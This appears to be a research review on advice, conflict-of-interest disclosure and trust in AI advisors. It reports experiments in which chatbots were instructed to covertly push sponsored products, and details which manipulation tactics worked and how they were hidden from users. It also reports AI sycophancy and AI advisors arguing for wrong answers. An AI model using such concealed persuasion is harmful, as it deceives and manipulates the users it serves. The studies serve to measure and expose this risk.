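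When people play for money against someone with a stake, their use of advice responds to incentives. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) had pairs of participants answer the same questions online. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, in what the researchers called spying, his actual answer. The pay-offs made the players partners, rivals or neither. Advice was least honest and information from the first player least influential when the players were rivals. When they had a choice, second players preferred to spy, which makes sense because a rival has less reason to falsify his own answer than his advice.

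Watson and Morgan wanted to explain why people in experiments often give others' answers less weight than they deserve, even when they would benefit from using them. Their results fit the idea that this is partly caution about others' motives. One result did not fit this idea. When players could choose whether to see advice or spy on someone's answer, advice influenced them more than spied answers did, and when they could not choose, it influenced them less, whatever the pay-offs.

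### Why disclosure can leave people worse off

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that requiring advisors to disclose a conflict of interest could harm their clients, even though disclosure should protect clients if they discount conflicted advice. Cain's dissertation of the same name details the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisors or estimators for six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisors examined each jar closely, knew that every value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own estimate. They earned $5 if they were within 50 cents of the true value and less if they were further off.

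Some advisors also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and half of the groups with this conflict disclosed it in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Advisor paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
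| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisors' suggestions by $4. Estimators made some allowance for the conflict, and the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew from $5.17 to $7.64. That increase was smaller than the rise in the suggestions and was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

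However, the coin jars are a poor test of calibration because participants tended to underestimate their value. Inflated advice therefore often moved estimates closer to the true value, and discounting that advice moved them further away. With disclosure, the average estimate of $18.14 almost matched the average true value of $18.16, but individual estimates were far off in both directions.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Its 261 participants knew more about what they were valuing, and each estimator kept the same advisor for all four rounds. Advisors with a conflict to disclose had to write out by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high. On average, advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed a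 conflict suggested $255,000, about $52,000 above their private estimates.

Advice recipients who read the disclosure put their own estimates about $26,000 below the advice, which removed only half of the exaggeration. They discounted significantly more than recipients who had no warning, but earned over a third less. Learning the true price of the previous house in the last two rounds didn't noticeably help them. In a later replication, advisors again exaggerated more after disclosure, but there was little sign that recipients discounted more. In the two studies combined, recipients still earned less with disclosure than without it. The effect on advisors is therefore better established than the effect on recipients.

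Cain suggests two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect listeners to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, as the advisor in the cheap-talk model does. They may also feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned. But advisors don't always react in these ways. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure increased bias when advisors thought the norm was to put themselves first, and reduced it when they thought the norm was to put clients first.

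Listeners have trouble discounting enough partly because of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward any number they have just considered. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50 percent too high or too low, such as a US population of 422 million or 141 million when the true figure was 281 million. Some students read that the person suggesting the answer wanted them to answer too high, and others that he wanted them to answer too low. A third group read only that he might have been trying to influence them one way or the other, and a fourth that the number was random. None of these warnings had a significant effect on the answers, so knowing which way the source was pushing did not help these students as it helps the rational listener in the two-card model.

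Anchoring also affects people who face an obvious advocate. In a 1999 mock-jury study by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, a plaintiff asked for $15 million to $50 million in one version of the case and $50 million to $150 million in another. The median award was $15 million in the first version and $50 million in the second. The plaintiff's interest in a larger award was obvious without a disclosure, and the judge had told the jurors that the attorneys' recommendations were not evidence.

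### Trusting advice less and following it more

People may correctly discount advice and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each advisor with a stranger who had to choose between two lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a preliminary test preferred it. Choosers saw all the prizes for both lotteries. Some advisors received a prize draw whichever lottery the chooser picked, and 93 percent of them recommended Lottery A. The rest received one only if the chooser picked Lottery B, and most of them recommended B.

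When advisors did not disclose their conflict of interest, 42 percent of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76 percent when advisors disclosed it. Among choosers whose advisor recommended the worse lottery, those who heard the disclosure were less likely to believe that the advisor had put the chooser's interests first. They also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more uncomfortable rejecting the recommendation. Telling someone that you gain from their choice can sound like asking for a favour. When the top prize was $50 instead of $20, only 30 percent of choosers took the worse lottery without disclosure, but 75 percent still took it with disclosure.

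Further experiments separated the effect of knowing about the conflict from the effect of social pressure. When the researchers told choosers about the conflict, and choosers knew that their advisor was unaware they had been told, 43 percent took the worse lottery. The share was 60 percent when the advisor knew they had been told, and 77 percent when the advisor told them himself. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups.

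Privacy also helped, but it removed only part of the pressure on choosers. When they decided in front of an advisor who had disclosed his conflict, 71 percent picked the worse lottery. This fell to 41 percent once he had left and they could change their minds. Among those who decided in private from the start, 42 percent picked the worse lottery after a disclosure and 12 percent without one.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and a patient might not accept a worse operation to avoid an awkward moment. But refusing a doctor's advice may also be awkward because the patient worries that it will signal distrust. In three experiments with medical scenarios and one with real money, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*Insinuation Anxiety*, 2018) found that people have this worry about advisors after a disclosure.

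Researchers who measured only trust would have counted these disclosures as a success, while looking only at choices might have led them to conclude that people hadn't noticed the conflict of interest.

### Warnings that people miss or misread

Marketing researchers call people's understanding of sellers' tactics and motives "persuasion knowledge." Applying it takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that mentally busy listeners tended to miss a salesperson's motive. A customer who is trying to follow an explanation, compare prices and answer politely has little attention left to wonder why the salesperson brought up one model first.

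Written disclosures also compete with other information for readers' attention. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, studied disclosures on online blogs in one field study and five experiments. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, as many regulators want, but they appeared among a lot of other information. Readers could take them as a sign of the blogger's expertise, and the effect depended on whether they processed the disclosure automatically or deliberately. Someone skimming a post may see that a manufacturer works with the blogger and conclude that the blogger knows the product well. A "sponsored" label on a news article or search result carries a similar risk, because readers learn that someone paid but seldom learn how the payment affected what they see.

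This helps explain why laboratory results on disclosure conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is deliberately lying. Real conflicts are usually less clear. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in its drug, and a patient who sees no sign of dishonesty may decide there is nothing to correct for because, like the younger children in Mills and Keil's study, she is looking for a lie and overlooks bias.

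### Whether people are gullible

Some researchers think that people believe what they hear by default. Daniel Gilbert's experiments with invented Hopi words suggested this, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine has argued something similar from research on lie detection. Mascaro and Morin note that no simple behavioural sign reliably identifies a liar, and that both laypeople and experts do badly when they judge by behaviour alone. In such tests, people typically classify about 54 percent of statements correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

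With accuracy that low, believing everyone is often the better policy. Suppose 5 of every 100 statements are lies, and a listener judges both lies and truths correctly 54 percent of the time. If she acts on her judgments, she will catch about 3 of the lies but reject about 44 true statements. American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, so in ordinary conversation she would lose more by doubting people than by trusting them. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* uses lie-detection research to argue for a more trusting view of communication than the one Sperber and his co-authors defend, in which communication depends less on listeners' vigilance.

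However, low rates of lying in everyday life are a poor guide to how advisors with a stake behave. In the first lottery experiment, 7 percent of advisors recommended the worse option when they had nothing to gain from it, and 77 percent did so when they had an undisclosed incentive. Sperber and colleagues accordingly see other people's interests and honesty as the major problem in communication, ahead of their competence. Lie-detection tests also tend to leave out the speaker's incentives, which Bond and Howard's judges used so successfully. The 54 percent figure is good evidence that people can't detect dishonesty from a speaker's manner, but it doesn't show that they ignore motives.

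The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors on the 2010 paper, answers the charge that people are gullible by arguing that they are hard to mislead about things that matter to them. Some of the evidence here supports him. Children stopped trusting the puppet after a single false hint, and fewer people took an advisor's advice to choose the worse lottery when the prizes were larger, as long as he did not disclose his conflict of interest. In both cases they could check the advice against either the result of the last round or a full list of prizes.

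The house-price experiment is harder to reconcile with Mercier's view. The estimators had money at stake and knew which way the advisor's conflict of interest would bias the advice, but still gave it too much weight. They lacked a good independent estimate of the price, which is also why they needed an advisor. People seem to resist misleading claims fairly well when they can compare them with something they know, and much less well when the advisor is their main source of information.

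### When people discount a human advisor's motive

Across these studies, people are most likely to discount an advisor's motive when:

- they know which choice benefits the advisor, and something prompts them to think about it;
- they have attention to spare when the advice arrives;
- they suspect deliberate deception, since they often overlook sincere bias;
- the advisor is not their own doctor or a member of their own profession;
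- they have their own information about the options, or have already seen the advisor's advice turn out badly;
- they can turn the advice down without the advisor watching.

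## Whether people attribute motives to machines

Perceived neutrality is the belief that a machine has no stake in what the user decides. A user who believes this has no reason to be vigilant about a chatbot's motives, even if she would be vigilant about a salesman's. In the formal model, an advisor with no stake in the decision ranks the options in the order best for the user, even if he is only slightly benevolent. She can therefore trust a machine's advice without believing that it cares about her.

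Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the broader mental shortcut of assuming that a source is objective, precise and unbiased because it is a machine. This shortcut treats competence and impartiality as one quality. A pocket calculator can be trusted to have both, but the bank's chatbot in the fund experiment could calculate correctly and still promote whichever fund its instructions named. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Li in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones. The paper also suggests that one reason chatbots seem neutral is that they lack the visible signs of race, gender and class that people notice at once in a human advisor.

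Some users describe even personal advice from AI as unbiased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) quotes one user's praise for an AI's "helpful guidance free from bias". Such remarks show that some people believe this but not how common the belief is, since many who hold it would not think to mention it.

### Bad offers from a machine

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) compared consumers' reactions to offers from AI and human agents. One scenario involved concert tickets and another ride prices. Garvey told the Detroit television station WXYZ that in the second, a ride to a restaurant cost $15 and the ride back cost several times as much. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more likely to buy and more satisfied if it came from the AI, but they responded more positively to the human when the offer was better than expected.

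Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions consumers perceived. People read a high price from a human agent as selfish and a low one as kind, and both reactions are weaker when the agent is a machine. Making the machine more humanlike strengthens the intentions people see in it. Stone reports in *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing* that a service robot with a humanlike body and face got a warmer response to a good offer than a more machinelike agent did. By the same reasoning, people would blame a humanlike robot more for a bad offer. The researchers advise companies to choose how humanlike an agent looks according to the situation.

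The passenger in the ride scenario could see the price, so she had nothing to detect. But she held it against the seller more when a person quoted it than when a program did. Part of that difference may be reasonable. A human agent who could have waived the surcharge but did not has made a choice about her, while a program that applies one rule to everybody has not singled her out. Still, the company chose the rule and collects the higher fare either way, so a customer who resents the fare only when a person quotes it has overlooked the company's gain.

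Companies can take advantage of this. Kim, one of the researchers, recommends using an AI representative to announce unexpectedly high prices, cancellations and rejections, and a human to announce upgrades and rebates. Stone calls the effect a "blind spot" for consumers and reports that the researchers see an ethical dilemma in using AI to get around resistance to poor offers.

Accepting an offer is still different from taking advice. The passenger can learn most of what she needs to know from the price of a ride, but the saver asks the bank's chatbot for help because she can't tell from the fees alone which fund is better.

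### Repeated advice from a possibly biased bot

*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studied advice directly, with 262 participants from Waseda University in Japan. In the game, an advisor gives a guesser advice about the colour of a hidden pot, which is equally likely to be blue or red. Each ball drawn from the pot has a 60 percent chance of matching its colour. In every round, the advisor draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and tells the guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guesses the pot's colour. The pot stays the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and nobody learns its colour until the end.

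An unbiased advisor earned points when the guess was right, while a biased one earned points whenever the guesser picked the advisor's assigned colour. Guessers knew only the chance that their advisor was unbiased, which was 50, 80 or 100 percent. In most conditions they drew no balls of their own.

A guesser without her own information should follow every hint, because a biased advisor's hint is no less informative than her own guess and an unbiased advisor's hint is more informative. But participants paired with a possibly biased human followed the hints only about 75 percent of the time. They were less likely to follow an advisor who had just changed his hint, and less likely the longer he had repeated the same one. Kamijo and colleagues interpret the reaction to changed hints as doubt about the advisor's knowledge, and the reaction to repetition as suspicion of his motives. Another condition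 supports this interpretation. When participants knew that the human advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow him, but a changed hint still did.

In other sessions, a computer program took the advisor's place. It could be biased too, and the researchers explained its rules to participants, including a 10 percent chance of error in each hint. Participants followed the program's hints 6.1 percentage points more often than a human's, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 44 guessers whose advisor was biased, the difference was a statistically significant 15.2 points.

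The regression results suggest that participants complied more with bots because they were much less alert to a bot's bias than to a human's, as one would expect if they saw the machine as neutral. They seem to have been equally alert to a lack of knowledge in both. When the advisor might be biased, a changed hint cut the odds of compliance by more than half, whether the advisor was a human or a bot. But each further repetition of a hint cut the odds by about 22 percent for a human and only about 6 percent for a bot.

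Kamijo and colleagues attribute the higher compliance with bots to a belief that bots lack hidden agendas, but participants' stated beliefs do not fit this explanation. After the game, participants could earn money by accurately reporting how likely they thought it was that their advisor had been unbiased. They gave bots a probability about 5.6 points lower than humans, after adjustment for the advisor's actual type and the number of times the hint had changed. Participants were therefore slightly more suspicious of bots, even though they followed bots' advice more.

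The length of the games may explain part of the puzzle. Games with bots lasted 20 rounds, compared with 10 for games with possibly biased humans, and an advisor who changes his hint three times in 20 rounds looks more stubborn than one who does so three times in 10. People may also recognise a machine's bias without resenting it. They might defy a person who misleads them for money, but not a program that gives the hint "red" every time because it follows a rule. The consumers in the ride scenario may have reacted similarly.

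Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to chatbots. Each bot condition had only 18 to 20 guessers, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. The bot was a simple program whose rules everyone knew, which could itself have raised compliance. Following the bot also did no harm. Guessers with a bot were correct about 10 percentage points more often, though this difference was also just short of significance. The experiment therefore offers evidence that people react less strongly to possible bias in a machine than in a human, in a setting where the stronger reaction was the mistake.

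### Higher ratings and unchanged donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let people talk to their advisors. Their 572 participants included decision-makers and human advisors. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and the rest got no advice.

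Participants rated the AI advisors as more trustworthy than the human ones by 0.92 standard deviations, conventionally a large difference. They also found the AI advisors more rational and more convincing, but more sycophantic by 0.63 standard deviations, meaning that the advice seemed closer to their initial opinion and more reassuring about it. They were right about the sycophancy, since 87 percent of AI advisors in the transcripts affirmed what the user wanted to do, compared with 47 percent of human advisors.

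The donations did not follow the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise enough that AI advice could have cut donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

Among advisors who suggested an amount, the AI and the humans recommended almost the same donation, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. Even if participants had followed the AI far more closely, their donations would have been about the same, so the results don't show that people admire AI advice and then sensibly ignore it. Neither kind of advisor gained anything from the decision, so participants had no conflict of interest to notice or resist. A high trust rating becomes harmful only when an advisor recommends something that the user would otherwise have been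 right to refuse.

The AI's suggestions were close to the human ones because it adapted to the people it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An operator who tested the model only this way would have badly misjudged the advice it gave in conversation.

Participants who saw an advisor as more sycophantic also tended to see it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −.4 for both AI and human advisors. This is a weakness in motive vigilance, because salesmen often begin by agreeing with the customer. If a chatbot praised the saver's interest in low commissions before recommending Fund A, she might find it less manipulative because of the praise.

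The lottery experiments with human advisors showed the opposite mismatch: disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but follow it more. Trust ratings can therefore mislead in both directions, so researchers who want to know whether an AI advisor could steer people need to measure what people choose.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on advisors using questions that had correct answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers prompted the AI to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisors, participants relied on the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and on the human's 65 percent. The preference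 for AI therefore appears in behaviour when the advisor argues for a particular answer. But the AI may have argued better, so this result alone doesn't show that people were less vigilant because the advisor was a machine.

### Real features that carry less information

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, offers a theory of why people might be less vigilant toward chatbots. Building on the account of vigilance by Sperber and his co-authors, he proposes that people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. He argues that a chatbot gives them few such reasons because it is fluent, helpful and apparently disinterested, which he regards as real features of the system rather than a disguise.

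These features can mislead people because they are informative in humans. A person who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, helping someone takes time and attention, which suggests goodwill, and a person with nothing to gain has no motive to mislead. A language model, however, produces equally polished sentences whether they are true or false, and it helps everyone with almost no effort. Its lack of interests of its own is no evidence of its reliability. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals".

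People know how to discount claims that take no effort to make, such as an advertisement that calls its product the best. Maynard gives three reasons why they might not discount a chatbot's answers in the same way. The answers seem to have taken effort, they respond to the user's own situation, and they lack the visible self-interest that makes people wary of advertisers. Because the conversation looks like help, people may never apply the persuasion knowledge they use against sellers.

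Much of the evidence that fits this theory also fits a simpler one, that AI systems are just good at persuading. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from human advisors, and gave more facts and reasons. A person who did the same would probably also have seemed more convincing. To separate the theories, an experiment has to keep the words the same and change who people think wrote them, or compare the effect of fluency in AI text with its effect in equally fluent human text. Maynard proposes experiments of the second kind and acknowledges that his hypothesis has not yet been tested directly.

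Some of his suggestions do go beyond ordinary persuasiveness, and the existing evidence on them is mixed:

- **People may miss sycophancy more often in an AI than in a human.** Participants in the donation experiment noticed that the AI was more sycophantic. It also flattered them much more, so they might still miss it more often at equal doses.
- **Sophisticated users may be more vulnerable.** Maynard presents this as speculation. He reasons that such users rely on AI more, trust themselves to spot its errors, and are better at finding justifications for what they already believe. Jones and colleagues found instead that people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion. Their puzzles, however, did not test experts who work with AI every day.
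- **An AI's apparent disinterest should lower people's guard even when it offers no arguments.** The experiments by Garvey and colleagues come closest to testing this, because a price is not an argument and consumers still tolerated a bad one better from a machine.

The theory also predicts that users who see an AI's mistakes will become more careful. In the puzzle experiments, participants who got feedback after each conversation went along 21 percent of the time with an AI that was always wrong and 67 percent of the time with one that was always right. Without feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 percent. But almost any theory of learning would predict that feedback helps, so this does little to support Maynard's in particular.

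The consumer research also complicates Maynard's suggestion that a machine's warmth sets off the trust people reserve for well-meaning humans. Garvey's consumers gave machines less credit for kindness, and they saw stronger intentions in machines that looked human. If Maynard is right, a warm and humanlike manner should make users less suspicious of a slanted chatbot, whereas Garvey's findings imply that it should make them more likely to wonder about the chatbot's motives. An experiment could test these predictions by giving the same slanted advice in a warm voice and a mechanical one. For now, there is better evidence that apparent disinterest lowers suspicion than that apparent warmth does.

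Maynard also limits his theory to AI designed to be useful and leaves out deliberate manipulation, so the theory doesn't cover cases like the bank's chatbot, where someone gains from the user's choice.

### Suspicion of the company behind the system

One reply is that users can direct their suspicion at the company. Customers know that a call-centre worker reads from a script someone else wrote, and they could think of a chatbot the same way. Maynard himself notes that the organisations deploying AI may have the self-interest that the system lacks.

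In a CNN poll from June 2026, reported by Good Morning America, 69 percent of Americans said they trusted companies developing AI tools "a little" or "not at all". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to Gizmodo, 59 percent of them were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, yet about half used chatbots. If both polls describe the same public, at least about a fifth of American adults use chatbots but have little or no trust in the companies that make them.

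People can distrust a company without expecting its chatbot's answers to be slanted. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults on whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, as a "neutral" tool. About 39 percent said no, 35 percent said yes and 26 percent were unsure, so the gap between yes and no is within the margin of error. The "no" answer was that generative AI "comes with a set of assumptions" however people use it, and the "yes" answer was that everything depends on how people use it. Someone could therefore choose "no" because of biased training data without considering that a sponsor might have paid for a recommendation.

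Beliefs about how chatbots work may also keep people from suspecting the operator. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research carried out in August 2025. Respondents were asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. 45 percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. People who picture a database will probably worry that an entry is wrong or out of date, and are less likely to imagine that the operator has instructed the system to favour a particular fund.

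Interviews with regular chatbot users show that they distrust news companies but not AI companies. *Action, Ease & Personalization*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports on interviews held in October 2025 with 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least weekly. They criticised news media for bias, commercial interest and sensationalism, but forgave chatbots that gave wrong answers. They disagreed about whether chatbots were biased, and many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators of other sources. The interviewees also liked that chatbots had no advertisements, which are a visible sign of commercial interest on news sites. In another study, described by Columbia Journalism Review, all 20 participants preferred getting information from AI to visiting a publisher directly, and participants described AI platforms as less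 biased.

Frequent users are unrepresentative of the wider public, which is more sceptical. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 20 percent of people across the countries it surveyed trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44 percent among people who used chatbots and 17 percent among those who did not. Use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The question covers trust in general, so someone could answer "no" because chatbots make mistakes.

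When a human stands between the user and the system, people tend to judge the human. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with an advisor, and an AI assistant sometimes corrected the advisor's mistakes. The mistakes lowered trust in the advisor, but the corrections did not raise trust in the AI. Participants judged errors rather than motives, but their judgments suggest how much people rely on having a person to hold responsible. A customer who talks only to a chatbot has no such person in the conversation and may not know which company wrote the chatbot's instructions.

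General distrust of AI companies is also a poor way to judge a particular recommendation, because it lowers trust in everything the chatbot recommends, including advice that goes against the operator's interest. The disclosure that does not name a card has the same effect in the two-card model.

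## Experiments with AI advisors that promote a product

Two large experiments from 2026 tested chatbots that promoted products, unlike the chatbot that advised people on charitable donations, which had no stake in how much they gave. In one experiment, shoppers chose an e-book and then answered questions about whether they had noticed any bias. In the other, savers chose between two index funds. One fund was always worse for them, so the researchers could tell whether the promotion led savers to make a mistake.

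### A shopping chatbot with favourites

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. No publisher had paid for this, and the sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

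About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- In the search condition, participants used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time. The two sponsored books came first, and nothing marked them as sponsored.
- In the neutral chat condition, participants told a chatbot what they wanted to read, and it showed them five books at a time. The sponsored book came first, but all five had their ordinary catalogue descriptions.
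- In the persuasion condition, the chatbot wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to push users strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- In the labelled condition, the chatbot also pushed the sponsored book, but participants knew in advance that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- In the concealed condition, the chatbot had to persuade users without letting them notice, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

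Each chatbot ran on one of five models that were among the most capable in early 2026. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b).

The researchers measured whether participants picked a sponsored book, whether they preferred to keep their book or swap it for $1, and how well they detected bias. To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score was the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no bias.

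| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average detection score | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Putting those books first made little difference, and people using the neutral chatbot did not choose them significantly more often than people using the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The concealed version still raised them by 14 points.

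All five models could persuade people to choose sponsored products. In the persuasion condition, the share of sponsored choices ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

### Most shoppers noticed nothing

Most people with low detection scores had not noticed any bias, and few had sensed one without being able to tell which book it favoured. In the persuasion condition, fewer than a quarter of participants reported any bias, but on average 80 percent of the books those participants named were sponsored. In the concealed condition, the average was 68 percent.

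Comparing the two columns gives a minimum for how many people the chatbot influenced without their noticing. Persuasion moved at least 34 of every 100 participants to a sponsored book, but only 22 of every 100 reported a bias. Even if everyone who noticed the bias also changed their choice, about 12 in 100 must have changed theirs without noticing. The true number is probably higher, since some of those who noticed will have resisted.

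Inexperience with chatbots is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Participants could also see evidence of the promotion. In the persuasion condition, the description of a sponsored book was on average 67 words longer than those of the other books in the same set of recommendations. But a shopper may take a long, warm description to mean that the book suits her best, as it would if the chatbot were honest.

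The wording of the question also matters. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Someone in the labelled condition could have seen every label and still answered no because they did not consider open advertising to be bias, so the 39.9 percent who answered yes can't be taken as the share who saw the labels. The researchers similarly suspect that participants registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Asking which books were sponsored would have separated people who missed the labels from people who saw them but did not consider them a sign of bias.

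Participants also rated their overall experience with the persuading chatbot as highly as with the neutral one. Both averaged 4.16 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the search page.

### Why belittling the alternatives predicted success

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, two of the researchers read a sample of conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that made a book more attractive and five that made it less so. The researchers then used three language models to detect these techniques in all 1,207 conversations from the three persuasion conditions. A technique counted only if all three models detected it, and the combined results closely matched the human readers' judgments.

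In the persuasion condition, the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, and links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of the other books more often included caveats and warnings (by 55 points) or were flat and gave no reason to be interested (by 42 points). Demonstrably false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare, at 3 points, but claims about a book's acclaim that could not be confirmed from the catalogue were 43 points more common.

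Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot belittled the alternatives, but praise did not predict their choice. The researchers estimated that a user was 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot attached caveats to every ordinary book and no sponsored one than if it used caveats evenly. The corresponding differences were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the user's tastes.

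Part of the reason is that a technique used in nearly every conversation cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. Praise may have helped in all of them, but testing this would require an experiment that leaves it out of some conversations.

Belittling the alternatives may also be hard for people to detect, even when they are alert to a seller's motives, though the experiment did not test this explanation. When a shopper is choosing one book out of five, a lukewarm sentence about a rival helps the sponsored book as much as a compliment does. People expect sellers to praise their goods and can discount the praise. But a warning that a novel is slow to get going sounds candid, because a seller who gained equally from every book would have no reason to give it. The warning looks self-serving only to someone who knows which book the chatbot is promoting.

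The estimates are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own techniques in response to each user. For example, a reader who asks for something cheerful gives the chatbot good reason to add caveats about the sad books, and she may also be easier to satisfy with a sponsored book that happens to be cheerful. When the researchers controlled for writing style, the estimates for all three techniques shrank and fell just short of statistical significance.

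When the chatbots had to conceal their intent, they cut back on some of these techniques. The difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, the difference in personal appeals halved, and the difference in caveats fell from 55 points to 38. Changes in technique statistically accounted for more than half of the drop in sponsored choices between the persuasion and concealed conditions. An operator who wants to avoid notice therefore loses some sales, but only about a third in this experiment.

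The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, so they could not check the chatbot's claims against reviews or a sample chapter, as an ordinary shopper might. The results therefore show how well people detect slant from the conversation alone, and shoppers who check elsewhere may do better.

### After the debriefing

After participants had chosen between the book and $1, the researchers explained the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. In the persuasion condition, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6 to 32.4 percent. Twenty-six people gave up their book, about one in six of those who had first chosen it, and five others switched from the money to the book. The net fall was also about 5 points in the labelled and concealed conditions. It was about 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 1 point with search, where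 it was not statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the falls as psychological reactance, a negative response to feeling manipulated. The falls could also reflect a sensible correction. Someone who wanted a book mainly because the chatbot called it perfect for her has good reason to want it less after learning that the chatbot would have praised whichever book the software had picked. The debriefing changed as many minds in the labelled condition as in the conditions without a warning. This is the most surprising result, because participants in the labelled condition already knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books and had seen which ones.

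Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created "genuine conviction" and not just superficial compliance. But the keep rates would be similar if the books were close substitutes. All five books in a set were among the catalogue's nearest matches to the reader's request, and the one the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. A reader who would have been content with any of them lost very little by taking the sponsored one. Participants in all conditions were about equally confident that their book suited them, but in the persuasion conditions a chatbot had just told them that it did.

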